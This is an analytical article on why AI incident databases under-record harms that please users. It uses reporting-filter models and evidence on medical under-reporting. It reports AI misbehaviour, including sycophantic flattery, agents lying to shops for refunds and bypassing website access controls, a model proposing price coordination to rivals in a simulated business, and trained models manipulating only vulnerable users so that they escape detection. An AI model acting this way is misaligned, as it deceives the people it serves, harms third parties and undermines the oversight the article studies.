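# Selection bias in AI incident reports when harmful misbehaviour pleases the user

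## What counts as an AI incident, and who reports one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. Much of what outsiders know about AI failures in everyday use comes from incident databases, which are public collections of such events built mostly from news articles and voluntary submissions. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from all the cases that occurred. It affects any collection of accidents that depends on people coming forward, but with AI it has an unusual source, because some failures please the user. A chatbot may praise a bad plan, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) may lie to a shop to get its user a refund. In both cases the user is satisfied and has little reason to complain.

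### Incident databases and their models

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled it on the US database of aviation accidents and incidents and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software weakness a fixed number that everyone can use to refer to it. Aviation distinguishes accidents from incidents, but AI databases do not. A cockpit fire that burns the crew is an accident, while one that someone quickly puts out is an incident, because it raised the risk of an accident.

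The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system has allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The system need not be the main cause, as long as the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Annoyance does not qualify, and a wrong answer that nobody relied on usually does not either.

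The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a second large collection with a narrower list of harms. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025) observed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no definition of an AI incident has won general acceptance.

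The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident covers alleged harms, so someone has to allege a harm before it counts. The database's guide puts harm that has not yet occurred, or that nobody has yet detected, in a separate category called an "AI issue". This matters for harms that please the user, because a harm that nobody notices is not an incident under these rules, however serious it is.

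The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of reporting: mandatory reporting by organisations; voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, usually to an agency or professional body; and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. The EU's AI Act and a California law require certain AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The public record therefore depends on people who choose to report, all of whom are voluntary reporters in the broad sense. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors to the AI Incident Database read an article about an incident and send it in. By then somebody has already noticed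 the harm, blamed an AI system and told a journalist or a court.

*E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a spontaneous report as an unsolicited message from a health professional or consumer about an adverse drug reaction. Such reports can reveal rare reactions that earlier trials missed, but their number varies with media attention and the time since a drug's launch. According to the guidance, the absence of a signal does not prove that there is no problem.

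In active surveillance, investigators first choose a population and then look for every harm in it. They might send a short survey to each patient who fills a prescription, or go through the medical records at a sample of hospitals. Because they know how many people they examined, they can often calculate a rate. The number of people, conversations or tasks in which a harm could have occurred is called the exposure, and voluntary reports don't include it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures involving AI agents, accordingly states that none of its counts estimates how often failures happen.

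Aviation uses both voluntary reports and automatically recorded data. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. A person who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from enforcement, which according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* is meant to encourage people to report lapses that might otherwise stay unknown. The FAA still advises against using the reports to establish trends, partly because the motivation to report varies so much between parts of the industry. Airlines also analyse the digital data that aircraft generate on normal flights, which do not depend on a pilot's decision to report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), this programme provides objective information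 unavailable by other means.

The AI databases copied the archive and left out the immunity. They had little choice, since a private database has no penalties to waive.

### Sycophancy, collusion and rule-breaking

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by someone who relied on ChatGPT for startup advice. The user noticed that it approved of everything and began giving it deliberately weak business ideas, and it approved of those too.

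Researchers have measured different things under the name "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, support for the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's political views and failure to question the user's framing of a problem. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (how highly the system rates the position or the person). A sycophantic reply need not contain a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines affirmation as sycophantic when it reduces independent reasoning, appropriate correction or what the paper calls epistemic integrity. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count on their own.

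Collusion is coordination between AI systems, or between a system and its user, that benefits them at others' expense. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road let software set their prices, and the two programs settle into not undercutting each other. Both owners earn more because drivers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the German petrol market among its case studies of collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level although no human designed them to collude.

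Rule-breaking for the user's benefit occurs when a system violates a law, a contract or someone else's policy to get the user what they asked for. In an everyday case, a customer asks an agent to get a refund, and the agent falsely tells the shop that the parcel never arrived.

### Three cases

These behaviours lead to three situations, which differ in who could notice the harm and who would want to report it.

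A contented user is someone who has been harmed by an AI system but is happy with it. Someone whose chatbot praised a hopeless business plan may put their savings into it. They see nothing to report while they still believe the praise, and if the business fails they may blame the market or the bank before the chatbot. Friends and relatives may notice the effects. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues described people who withdraw from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them that they are right and their friends are the problem. Those friends have a reason to complain but usually have no transcript. The company that runs the chatbot may have the transcript, but it has commercial reasons not to publicise the contents. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) use the term "invisible failure" for any case in which something went wrong and the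 user gave no overt sign of it. This category is broader than contented users because it also includes people who gave up and left.

In a third-party loss, the user gains and someone else loses. The person who loses has every reason to report it, if they find out. A false claim from an AI agent can look just like one from a customer, so a shop that detects the fraud may still not connect it with AI. Drivers who each pay a few cents too much for petrol are even less likely to notice, because only a comparison across the whole market would show the overcharge. The user may know what happened, but reporting it could mean returning the money or facing a penalty.

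An unwitting gain is a benefit to a user who does not know that the system broke a rule to obtain it. For example, a user asks an agent to collect competitors' prices and receives a spreadsheet, unaware that the agent got around a website's access controls. The nearest published category is the "boundary violation" in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The paper's example is an Asian student who asked an image tool to make her headshot more professional and got back a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. She could see the changes, whereas nothing in the spreadsheet shows how the agent got the prices. The website's owner might find the intrusion in server logs but may be unable to identify the agent, and the agent's operator might find it in the record of the agent's actions but may never look. A user who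 did learn of the breach would have to weigh reporting it against their own possible liability, which is the problem that immunity addresses in aviation.

A business can also benefit from an AI's misbehaviour without knowing it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted that the coordination had worked. An owner who looked only at the accounts would have seen good results but not the coordination.

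One event can fit two of these descriptions. If the customer never learns that the agent lied to the shop, the refund is both a third-party loss and an unwitting gain. Whether the customer knows still matters in practice, because an anonymous survey could uncover the lie only from a customer who knows about it.

### The objection that a satisfied user has not been harmed

A shop that has lost money has clearly been harmed, but it is harder to say whether a satisfied user has. If someone likes the way a chatbot talks to them, would choose it again and has no complaints, it seems presumptuous for a researcher to count them as harmed. People usually know better than outsiders what is good for them, and their satisfaction is the usual evidence that they got it.

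Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Roughly 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and slightly over 9% expressed serious concern. These figures are rough because the researchers counted by matching word lists, and people who post on the forum are not very typical of users. Still, some of the favourable posts are hard to dismiss. People dealing with trauma or isolation credited the chatbot's validation with helping them through a crisis. One commenter worried about a woman going through a divorce whom ChatGPT had flattered and never challenged. Another replied that outsiders did not know her inner experience and that this treatment was perhaps exactly what she needed.

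An observer can still judge harm by standards that do not depend on the user's mood. The easiest to apply is whether the reply left the user with a false belief. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the true answer, so a soothing false one fails them by their own standard. Their satisfaction is not evidence that the answer was harmless, since it rests on the mistake. But this standard covers only part of sycophancy, because no reference work can settle whether a poem is good or a quarrel was justified. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes asking whether the reply displaced independent judgement, which leaves much more to the assessor. Not every false belief amounts to an incident, either. For harmful chatbot replies, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for reliance, psychological injury or some comparable consequence.

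Defining an incident by the user's later regret still leaves the judgement to the user, but delays it. The idea is already present in 2021, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who want to make you "short-term happy" regardless of what follows (quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). ChatGPT's praise had persuaded one of the Reddit users that a project would succeed. When this user realised that the chatbot was a people-pleaser, they lost all motivation, quit and felt foolish for having trusted it. Even this case is ambiguous, because the project may have been a good one, in which case the disillusionment did some of the damage. People also regret only what they discover, so a count of actual regrets would leave out the harms that stay hidden. One could ask whether users would regret the exchange if they knew the facts, but then an outsider is again answering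 for them.

A loss to others can be counted as harm without deciding what is good for the user. A shop that loses out still has a claim even if the customer is happy. The same standard applies to some sycophancy, such as when a chatbot encourages one partner in an unfair grievance and the other partner suffers for it.

The charge of paternalism applies fully to counting comfort alone as harm. If an adult knows that the chatbot is being kind, wants solace rather than information and comes away believing nothing false, and nobody else loses anything, the exchange is not an incident, even if an observer would have preferred a blunter reply. The charge still has some force when a finding of harm depends on hypothetical regret or on an assessor's idea of good judgement, and a careful count would list such cases separately from false beliefs and losses to others. It also applies to looking for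 harm among contented users, since this can mean reading the private conversations of people who never asked for help.

### The missing cases

Some failures of this kind become public. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists documented harms, including financial loss, medical harm and delusional thinking. Its open questions for AI companies include whether they have received complaints about sycophancy and, if so, how many.

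One estimate suggests how much an incident database can miss. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations with US users during 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They combined percentages published by OpenAI with figures on chatbot use. The AI Incident Database held twelve matching incidents for that year, six of them about individual people. The comparison is loose because the estimate extends ChatGPT's figures to other chatbots and counts bad replies, most of which may have injured nobody. It also doesn't explain why the other conversations went unrecorded. Shame, privacy and the lack of visible injury would keep many of them out of a database even if every user had disliked the reply.

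AI failures go unreported for several reasons, and pleasing the user is only one of them. It is hard to separate this reason from the others, and so to find the failures that are missing from the record because of it.

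## How user satisfaction lowers the chance that a harm is recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass through before it appears in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it has to exist and survive (recording), and it has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to meet the database's definition of an incident (scope).

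Biases at these filters multiply. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media is likely to be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may go out of use before anyone notices the pattern. Mengesha and colleagues list biases such as media interest, language and incentives to disclose, but not user satisfaction, so its effect on each filter is largely a matter of inference.

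### Which filters satisfaction weakens

User satisfaction probably affects detection most. A traveller whose AI agent books the wrong flight will find out by the time they reach the airport, but a founder whose chatbot praises a bad business plan has little reason to check an answer they like and may not find out for a year. Gradual harms are especially hard to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report, so incident collections probably undercount them.

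Users who trust a chatbot find it harder to attribute a harm to it, and doing so also takes some technical knowledge. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour described in posts on X, notes that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as worth mentioning. Its sample therefore leans towards dramatic behaviour seen by people who understood it and were free to share it.

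Satisfaction has the least effect on recording, because the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation whether or not the user is satisfied. However, an angry user is more likely to take a screenshot.

Few people complain even when unhappy. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. A satisfied user has even less reason to complain, especially if an AI agent lied to get them a refund.

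User satisfaction affects capture and scope indirectly, because they depend more on journalists and database editors than on the user. Reporters need someone to interview and lawsuits need a plaintiff, and a satisfied user is less likely to be either. Every incident in *Safe by Benchmark* came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none through a child's own account. The AI Incident Database also requires an alleged harm, which is harder to allege on behalf of someone who insists that they are fine.

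### Expected numbers of records

Suppose that N harms of a certain kind occur. The expected number of records, R, is

R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of passing one filter, among the cases that have passed the earlier ones. The product of the six is the reporting probability, the chance that a harm of this kind ends up in the record.

Epidemiologists use the same multiplication for infectious diseases. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor and the authorities learn of 55% of those visits. Only about 30% of infections are therefore reported, so the true number is roughly 3.4 times the reported number. People without symptoms do not seek care because they do not know they are infected,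 and a contented user is in much the same position. Epidemiologists can find infections without symptoms by testing a sample of the whole population.

The table below compares two AI failures using invented numbers. In failure A, an agent books the wrong flight, which annoys the user. In failure B, a chatbot pleases the user by praising a bad business plan, and the user invests in it. For simplicity, every case passes the recording and scope filters.

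| | A: wrong booking | B: false praise |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance that they attribute it to the AI | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that they report it | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the database captures it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected records | 18 | 1.25 |

Wrong bookings were a tenth as common as false praise, but they appeared in the database about fourteen times as often.

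Most of the distortion comes from noticing, where the two failures differ by a factor of 16, compared with 5 in reporting and 1.8 in attribution. If the database introduced a simpler form, and people who had noticed false praise began to report it as often as travellers report wrong bookings, the expected number of records would rise from 1.25 to only 6.25. If people instead noticed false praise as often as wrong bookings, and nothing else changed, the number would rise to 20.

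The 1% chance of reporting may be too low for people who notice false praise. Flattery pleases people mainly while they believe it, and someone who sees through it may be angrier than a traveller with the wrong ticket. If half of these people reported it, the expected number of false-praise records would be 62.5, more than three times the number for wrong bookings. This concern applies less to rule-breaking on the user's behalf, because a customer who learns that the agent lied to get a refund still has the refund.

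The formula also covers only one possible reporter, the user. A third party, such as a shop that loses money to a false refund claim, may notice the loss, blame an AI system and report it, even if the user never would. If the harm is recorded through the user with probability u and through the shop with probability s, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one record is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − s).

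An analyst who sees only the number of records cannot infer the number of cases, because a few cases reported often can produce as many records as many cases reported rarely. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this for problems such as fallen trees, using residents' reports to city agencies in New York and Chicago. Once a first report establishes that a problem exists, dividing the number of later reports by the time in which they could have arrived gives an estimate of how fast people report that kind of problem. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as residents of others. But the method needs several people to come across the same problem, and usually only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot.

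### Comparing one period with another

A biased count can still show a trend correctly if the bias stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods: stable biases cancel out, provided that the measurement protocol is fixed. If q₁ and q₂ are the reporting probabilities in the two periods, then

R₂/R₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (q₂/q₁)

When q₁ and q₂ are equal, the last factor is 1 and expected records grow as fast as cases, even if the database misses 99.9% of them.

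White and Pagano (2010), in *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks*, proved a similar result for the reproductive number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Missing a constant share of cases doesn't affect the estimate, but the estimate is too low if the recorded share falls during the outbreak and too high if it rises. They applied this to an outbreak of H1N1 influenza in La Gloria, Mexico, where the first 16 days of data gave an estimate of 1.41. Allowing for a constant share of missing cases barely changed this estimate. But when they assumed that the recorded share had risen from 40% to 90%, the corrected estimate fell to between 1.05 (at which an outbreak hardly grows) and 1.29, depending on how many villagers had been infected in all.

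The recorded share of false praise cases could fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cases double from 10,000 to 20,000 while the chance that someone notices drops from 0.05 to 0.02, perhaps because a newer chatbot's compliments are more specific and seem more considered. Expected records fall from 1.25 to 1.0. Nobody could detect this difference in a real database, but with a thousand times as many cases, records would fall from 1,250 to 1,000, which would look like solid evidence of improvement.

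The error can reverse a policy conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues classify a harm by whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. If chatbot use grew by half while cases of false praise doubled, harm per conversation rose by a third. Under their scheme, this harm is "Escalating" and needs an urgent response. In the records alone, however, harm per conversation fell by almost half, which would be labelled "Mitigating" and suggest that existing safeguards were working.

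Mengesha and colleagues avoid this mistake by using database counts only as a lower limit on harm and building their main estimates from other sources, as in their case study of chatbots and self-harm. Their claim about cancelling biases is also correct as stated, because it applies only to stable ones. But a fixed protocol for counting incidents doesn't affect how observant users are. When a change in the AI's behaviour makes harm both more common and harder to notice, the bias changes along with the amount of harm.

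Other changes can also affect the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public attention to AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while news outlets may cover individual incidents less as AI becomes routine. It treats the resulting underreporting as probably the stronger effect, but does not measure it. Publicity about flattery could raise the count. If cases of false praise halved to 5,000 but the chance of noticing each one rose from 0.05 to 0.2, expected records would double to 2.5 even though the harm had become less common.

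### Bounds on the true rate

An analyst who does not know the reporting probability can still work out which true values are compatible with the records. If at most half of all wrong bookings go unrecorded, the 18 records imply a true number between 18 and 36. If as many as 99% may go unrecorded, there could have been 1,800, and at 99.9% there could have been 18,000. The upper limit is R/(1 − m), where R is the number of records and m is the largest share of cases that might be missing. As m approaches 1, this limit grows without bound, and the true number is then limited only by the exposure, which is the number of bookings made.

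The economist Charles Manski developed a general method for such problems, called partial identification. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied it to the first weeks of the pandemic, when few people had taken a test. The overall infection rate is the average of the rates among tested and untested people, weighted by each group's share of the population. Without further assumptions, the rate among the untested could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range for the overall rate is at least as wide as the untested share. In Illinois, where about 0.5% of people had taken a test by 6 April 2020, the range spanned at least 99.5 percentage points.

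Tests went mainly to people with symptoms or infected contacts, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested ones. Together with assumptions about the accuracy of the tests, this narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%. A follow-up, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), showed that stronger assumptions about how much testing favoured infected people narrow the range further but make the result less credible.

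Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds on AI incident databases, and note that the interval widens with the share of incidents that go unreported. Failures that please the user add a further difficulty. Suppose a company has a million conversations. Its staff read the 10,000 that users complained about, for whatever reason, and find false praise in 200 of them. Any number of the other 990,000, from none to all, could also contain false praise, so the true rate lies between 0.02% and 99.02%.

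Applied here, the assumption that worked in Illinois would be that unread conversations contain false praise no more often than those with complaints. This would cut the upper limit to 2%. But complaints come from dissatisfied users, and false praise tends to satisfy people, so it may well be more common among the conversations that nobody complained about. If so, the range runs from 2% to 99.02%. To choose between the two assumptions, the company would already have to know how satisfaction affects complaints.

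Staff could avoid this selection bias by reading 10,000 conversations chosen at random. If they found 200 cases of false praise, and could recognise it reliably, 2% would be a good estimate of the overall rate, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

### Fixing what users complain about

A developer that uses complaints to decide what to fix will tend to remove failures that annoy users and leave those that please them. Suppose the developer in the first example cuts wrong bookings from 1,000 to 100 and does nothing about false praise. The expected number of records for the two failures combined falls by 84%, from 19.25 to 3.05, while the number of harms falls by only 8%, from 11,000 to 10,100. This is inferred from the model and does not describe the known history of any product.

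In a stronger version of the argument, the developer also trains the system to win approval, so that pleasing failures become more common. Experiments give this version some support. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. For a given question and light training, the change in the chance of agreeing is approximately

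β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the chance that the chatbot agreed before this training and β is the strength of the training. Agreement therefore increases when the reward model gives higher average scores to replies that agree. A chatbot that was already almost certain to correct the user hardly changes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

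Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger batch increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Training on human preferences therefore favours flattery only on some questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ordinary users do, but they did not test this.

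*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot directly on users' approval, using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on these reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became bubblier, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also taught the chatbot to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more hearts.

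Han and colleagues suggested blocking the release of any model with a lower predicted rate of Love reactions, alongside separate checks for safety and factual accuracy. This rule could block an update that made the chatbot less flattering. But they did not measure false praise, so their experiment doesn't show whether it became more common.

Training on approval may also make failures harder to detect. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones while behaving appropriately with the rest. Most users of such a system would see nothing to complain about, and a tester posing as a typical user might find nothing wrong either.

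Developers do not have to wait for complaints, however. Shapira and colleagues think a developer with a reliable detector of agreement could reduce sycophancy relatively easily, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot endorses a false belief. Building the detector is harder, because users often imply their views without stating them. Noshin and colleagues also collected Reddit discussions in which some users complain about flattery, and a developer could act on those complaints.

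Random samples of conversations from successive versions of a product could refute the inference that, when a developer relies mainly on complaints, failures that please users decline more slowly than failures that annoy them. The inference would be wrong if both kinds declined equally fast despite that reliance. It would also lose its basis if users reported false praise about as often, per case, as other failures.

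## Evidence from medicine on what voluntary reporting misses

Medical researchers have often checked voluntary reporting by actively searching for harms and counting how many had also been reported. This gives a direct estimate of the probability that a harm is reported. AI incident databases lack such an estimate.

### Reports compared with active searches

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every study that had measured the under-reporting of drug side effects, by any method and in any setting, and found 37 from 12 countries. For each study, they calculated what percentage of the side effects found by intensive search had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies lay between 82% and 98%. Intensive searches miss some harms too, so the true percentages may be higher.

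Estimating the true number of side effects would therefore mean multiplying the number of reports by about 17 at the median, and by between 5.6 and 50 across the middle half of the studies. There is no single correction factor even in drug safety, a field with long experience of reporting.

Serious reactions were reported only a little more often. In five studies of general practice, the median proportion of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Another 19 studies each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

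Hospitals also collect reports about harm from surgery, infections and falls. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding such harm in the same 795 patients, drawn at random from the adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. One was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. Another was a set of indicators that a computer calculates from the diagnosis codes hospitals assign at discharge.

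The third was a trigger tool, a method of searching records for signs of possible harm and passing the matches to human reviewers. Nurses or pharmacists search the charts of discharged patients for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. A trigger need not be harmful in itself. An antidote, for example, may have helped the patient, but its use suggests that someone gave too much of another drug. When reviewers find a trigger, they read further to establish whether the patient was harmed and how severely, and a doctor then checks their conclusion.

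The three methods together found 393 harmful events. At one of the hospitals, a team led by doctors also read all the available records on the same patients, including their earlier medical history, to estimate what share of the harmed patients each method had identified.

| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
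| Coded indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Eight of the events ended in death, and none of those eight appeared in the voluntary reports, even though Classen and colleagues had chosen the hospitals for their established safety programmes.

The 1% figure warrants some caution. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute. They also defined harm broadly, including harm that no one could have prevented. More than half of the events (227) were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed some intervention, and hospital staff may see many of these as an ordinary part of treatment.

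The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) found a smaller gap. In 2012 it reported that hospitals had failed to capture 86% of harmful events, and in 2025 it put the figure at 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the later study covered 266 events among patients of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% of the events, so the share missed lies between 49% and 65%. The fall since 2012 doesn't prove that staff report more, because events also counted as captured if they appeared in surveillance systems that do not rely on reports.

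The reasons hospitals gave for missing events are more relevant to AI than the percentages. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to narrow definitions of harm. A user who thinks a chatbot's flattery is good service is making a similar judgement, without medical training to correct it.

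### Why doctors and patients do not report

In 1976 Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report side effects, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues used an extended version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance appeared in 56 of them. It covers not recognising a reaction, not knowing where to report it and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which includes lack of time and forgetting, appeared in 55. Complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, appeared in 30, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 29.

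These figures refer to studies, not people. In studies that found ignorance to be a factor, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. Training sessions increase reporting, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect wears off.

There is much less research on patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. Ignorance was again the most common factor, appearing in ten of them, followed by complacency and lethargy in six each. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job. Others saw no need to report a reaction they had expected or that had already passed.

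Neither review lists enjoyment of the drug as a reason for not reporting. This is only weak evidence that enjoyment makes no difference, because both reviews excluded studies of a single condition or treatment, which would rule out a study of people who take sedatives for pleasure. The closest listed reason is complacency, since patients who trust a product have little cause to suspect it. Between 15% and 36% of patients gave answers of this kind, depending on the study. None of the studies in either review described the people who did not answer the questionnaire, and people who ignore a survey may well ignore a reporting form too.

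### Notoriety bias and the Weber effect

Reporting also varies over time and between drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the main distortions that analysts of drug reports must allow for.

Notoriety bias is a rise in reports of a particular harm from a particular drug after publicity about it. A regulator's warning or a prominent article can cause this rise even if nobody has established that the drug is to blame, as happened with heart failure and a group of diabetes drugs called DPP-4 inhibitors. Similar drugs can also be affected. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because of muscle damage, other statins attracted reports of the same problem. Researchers disagree about how much notoriety bias matters. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, it was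 frequent in the past, but the latest studies give it less weight in the detection of new side effects. Analysts can check for it by comparing reports from before and after the publicity.

The Weber effect is a peak in reports during roughly the first 18 months after a drug's approval. If reports then decline, the drug may seem to have become safer when doctors have only got used to it. The evidence here is mixed too, and Cutroneo and colleagues warn that the pattern does not hold for all drugs.

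### When under-reporting cancels out

Analysts of drug reports usually do not know how many people took a drug or what share of harms went unreported. They can still ask whether a harm makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one drug. To do so, they sort all the reports in a database into four groups:

| | Harm of interest | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
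| All other drugs | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc

A ratio above 1 means the harm appears in a larger share of the reports about this drug than of the reports about the others. Analysts commonly treat it as a signal worth investigating if at least three reports mention the harm with this drug and the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1. Someone with medical knowledge then has to read the individual reports, because the ratio is calculated from what people report and does not measure the risk of taking the drug.

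The ratio has a useful property that follows from simple algebra. Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of cases behind a, b, c and d. Suppose that the reporting probability is always a drug factor multiplied by an event factor. The drug factor is u for the drug of interest and v for the others, and the event factor is s for the harm of interest and t for other harms. Then

a = A × u × s
b = B × u × t
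c = C × v × s
d = D × v × t

and therefore

ad/bc = (A × u × s × D × v × t) ÷ (B × u × t × C × v × s) = AD/BC

All four factors cancel, however small they are. If doctors report every harm from a new drug more readily, as the Weber effect implies, only u changes and the ratio stays the same. If people are reluctant to report dependence, whatever the drug, only s changes and the ratio still stays the same. The factors cancel exactly only if one factor fits all the other drugs and one fits all the other harms, which is at best roughly true of such mixed groups.

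It fails when people under-report one particular harm from one particular drug. If this reduces a to a fraction k of what it would otherwise be, the ratio becomes k × AD/BC, and k cannot be determined from the four counts. Notoriety bias raises the ratio in the same way, with k above 1.

The table below gives an example with invented numbers. The drug factor is 0.5 for Drug X and 1 for other drugs. The event factor is 2% for dependence and 10% for other harms.

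| | True cases | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on X | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Other harms from X | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Dependence on other drugs | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Other harms from other drugs | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

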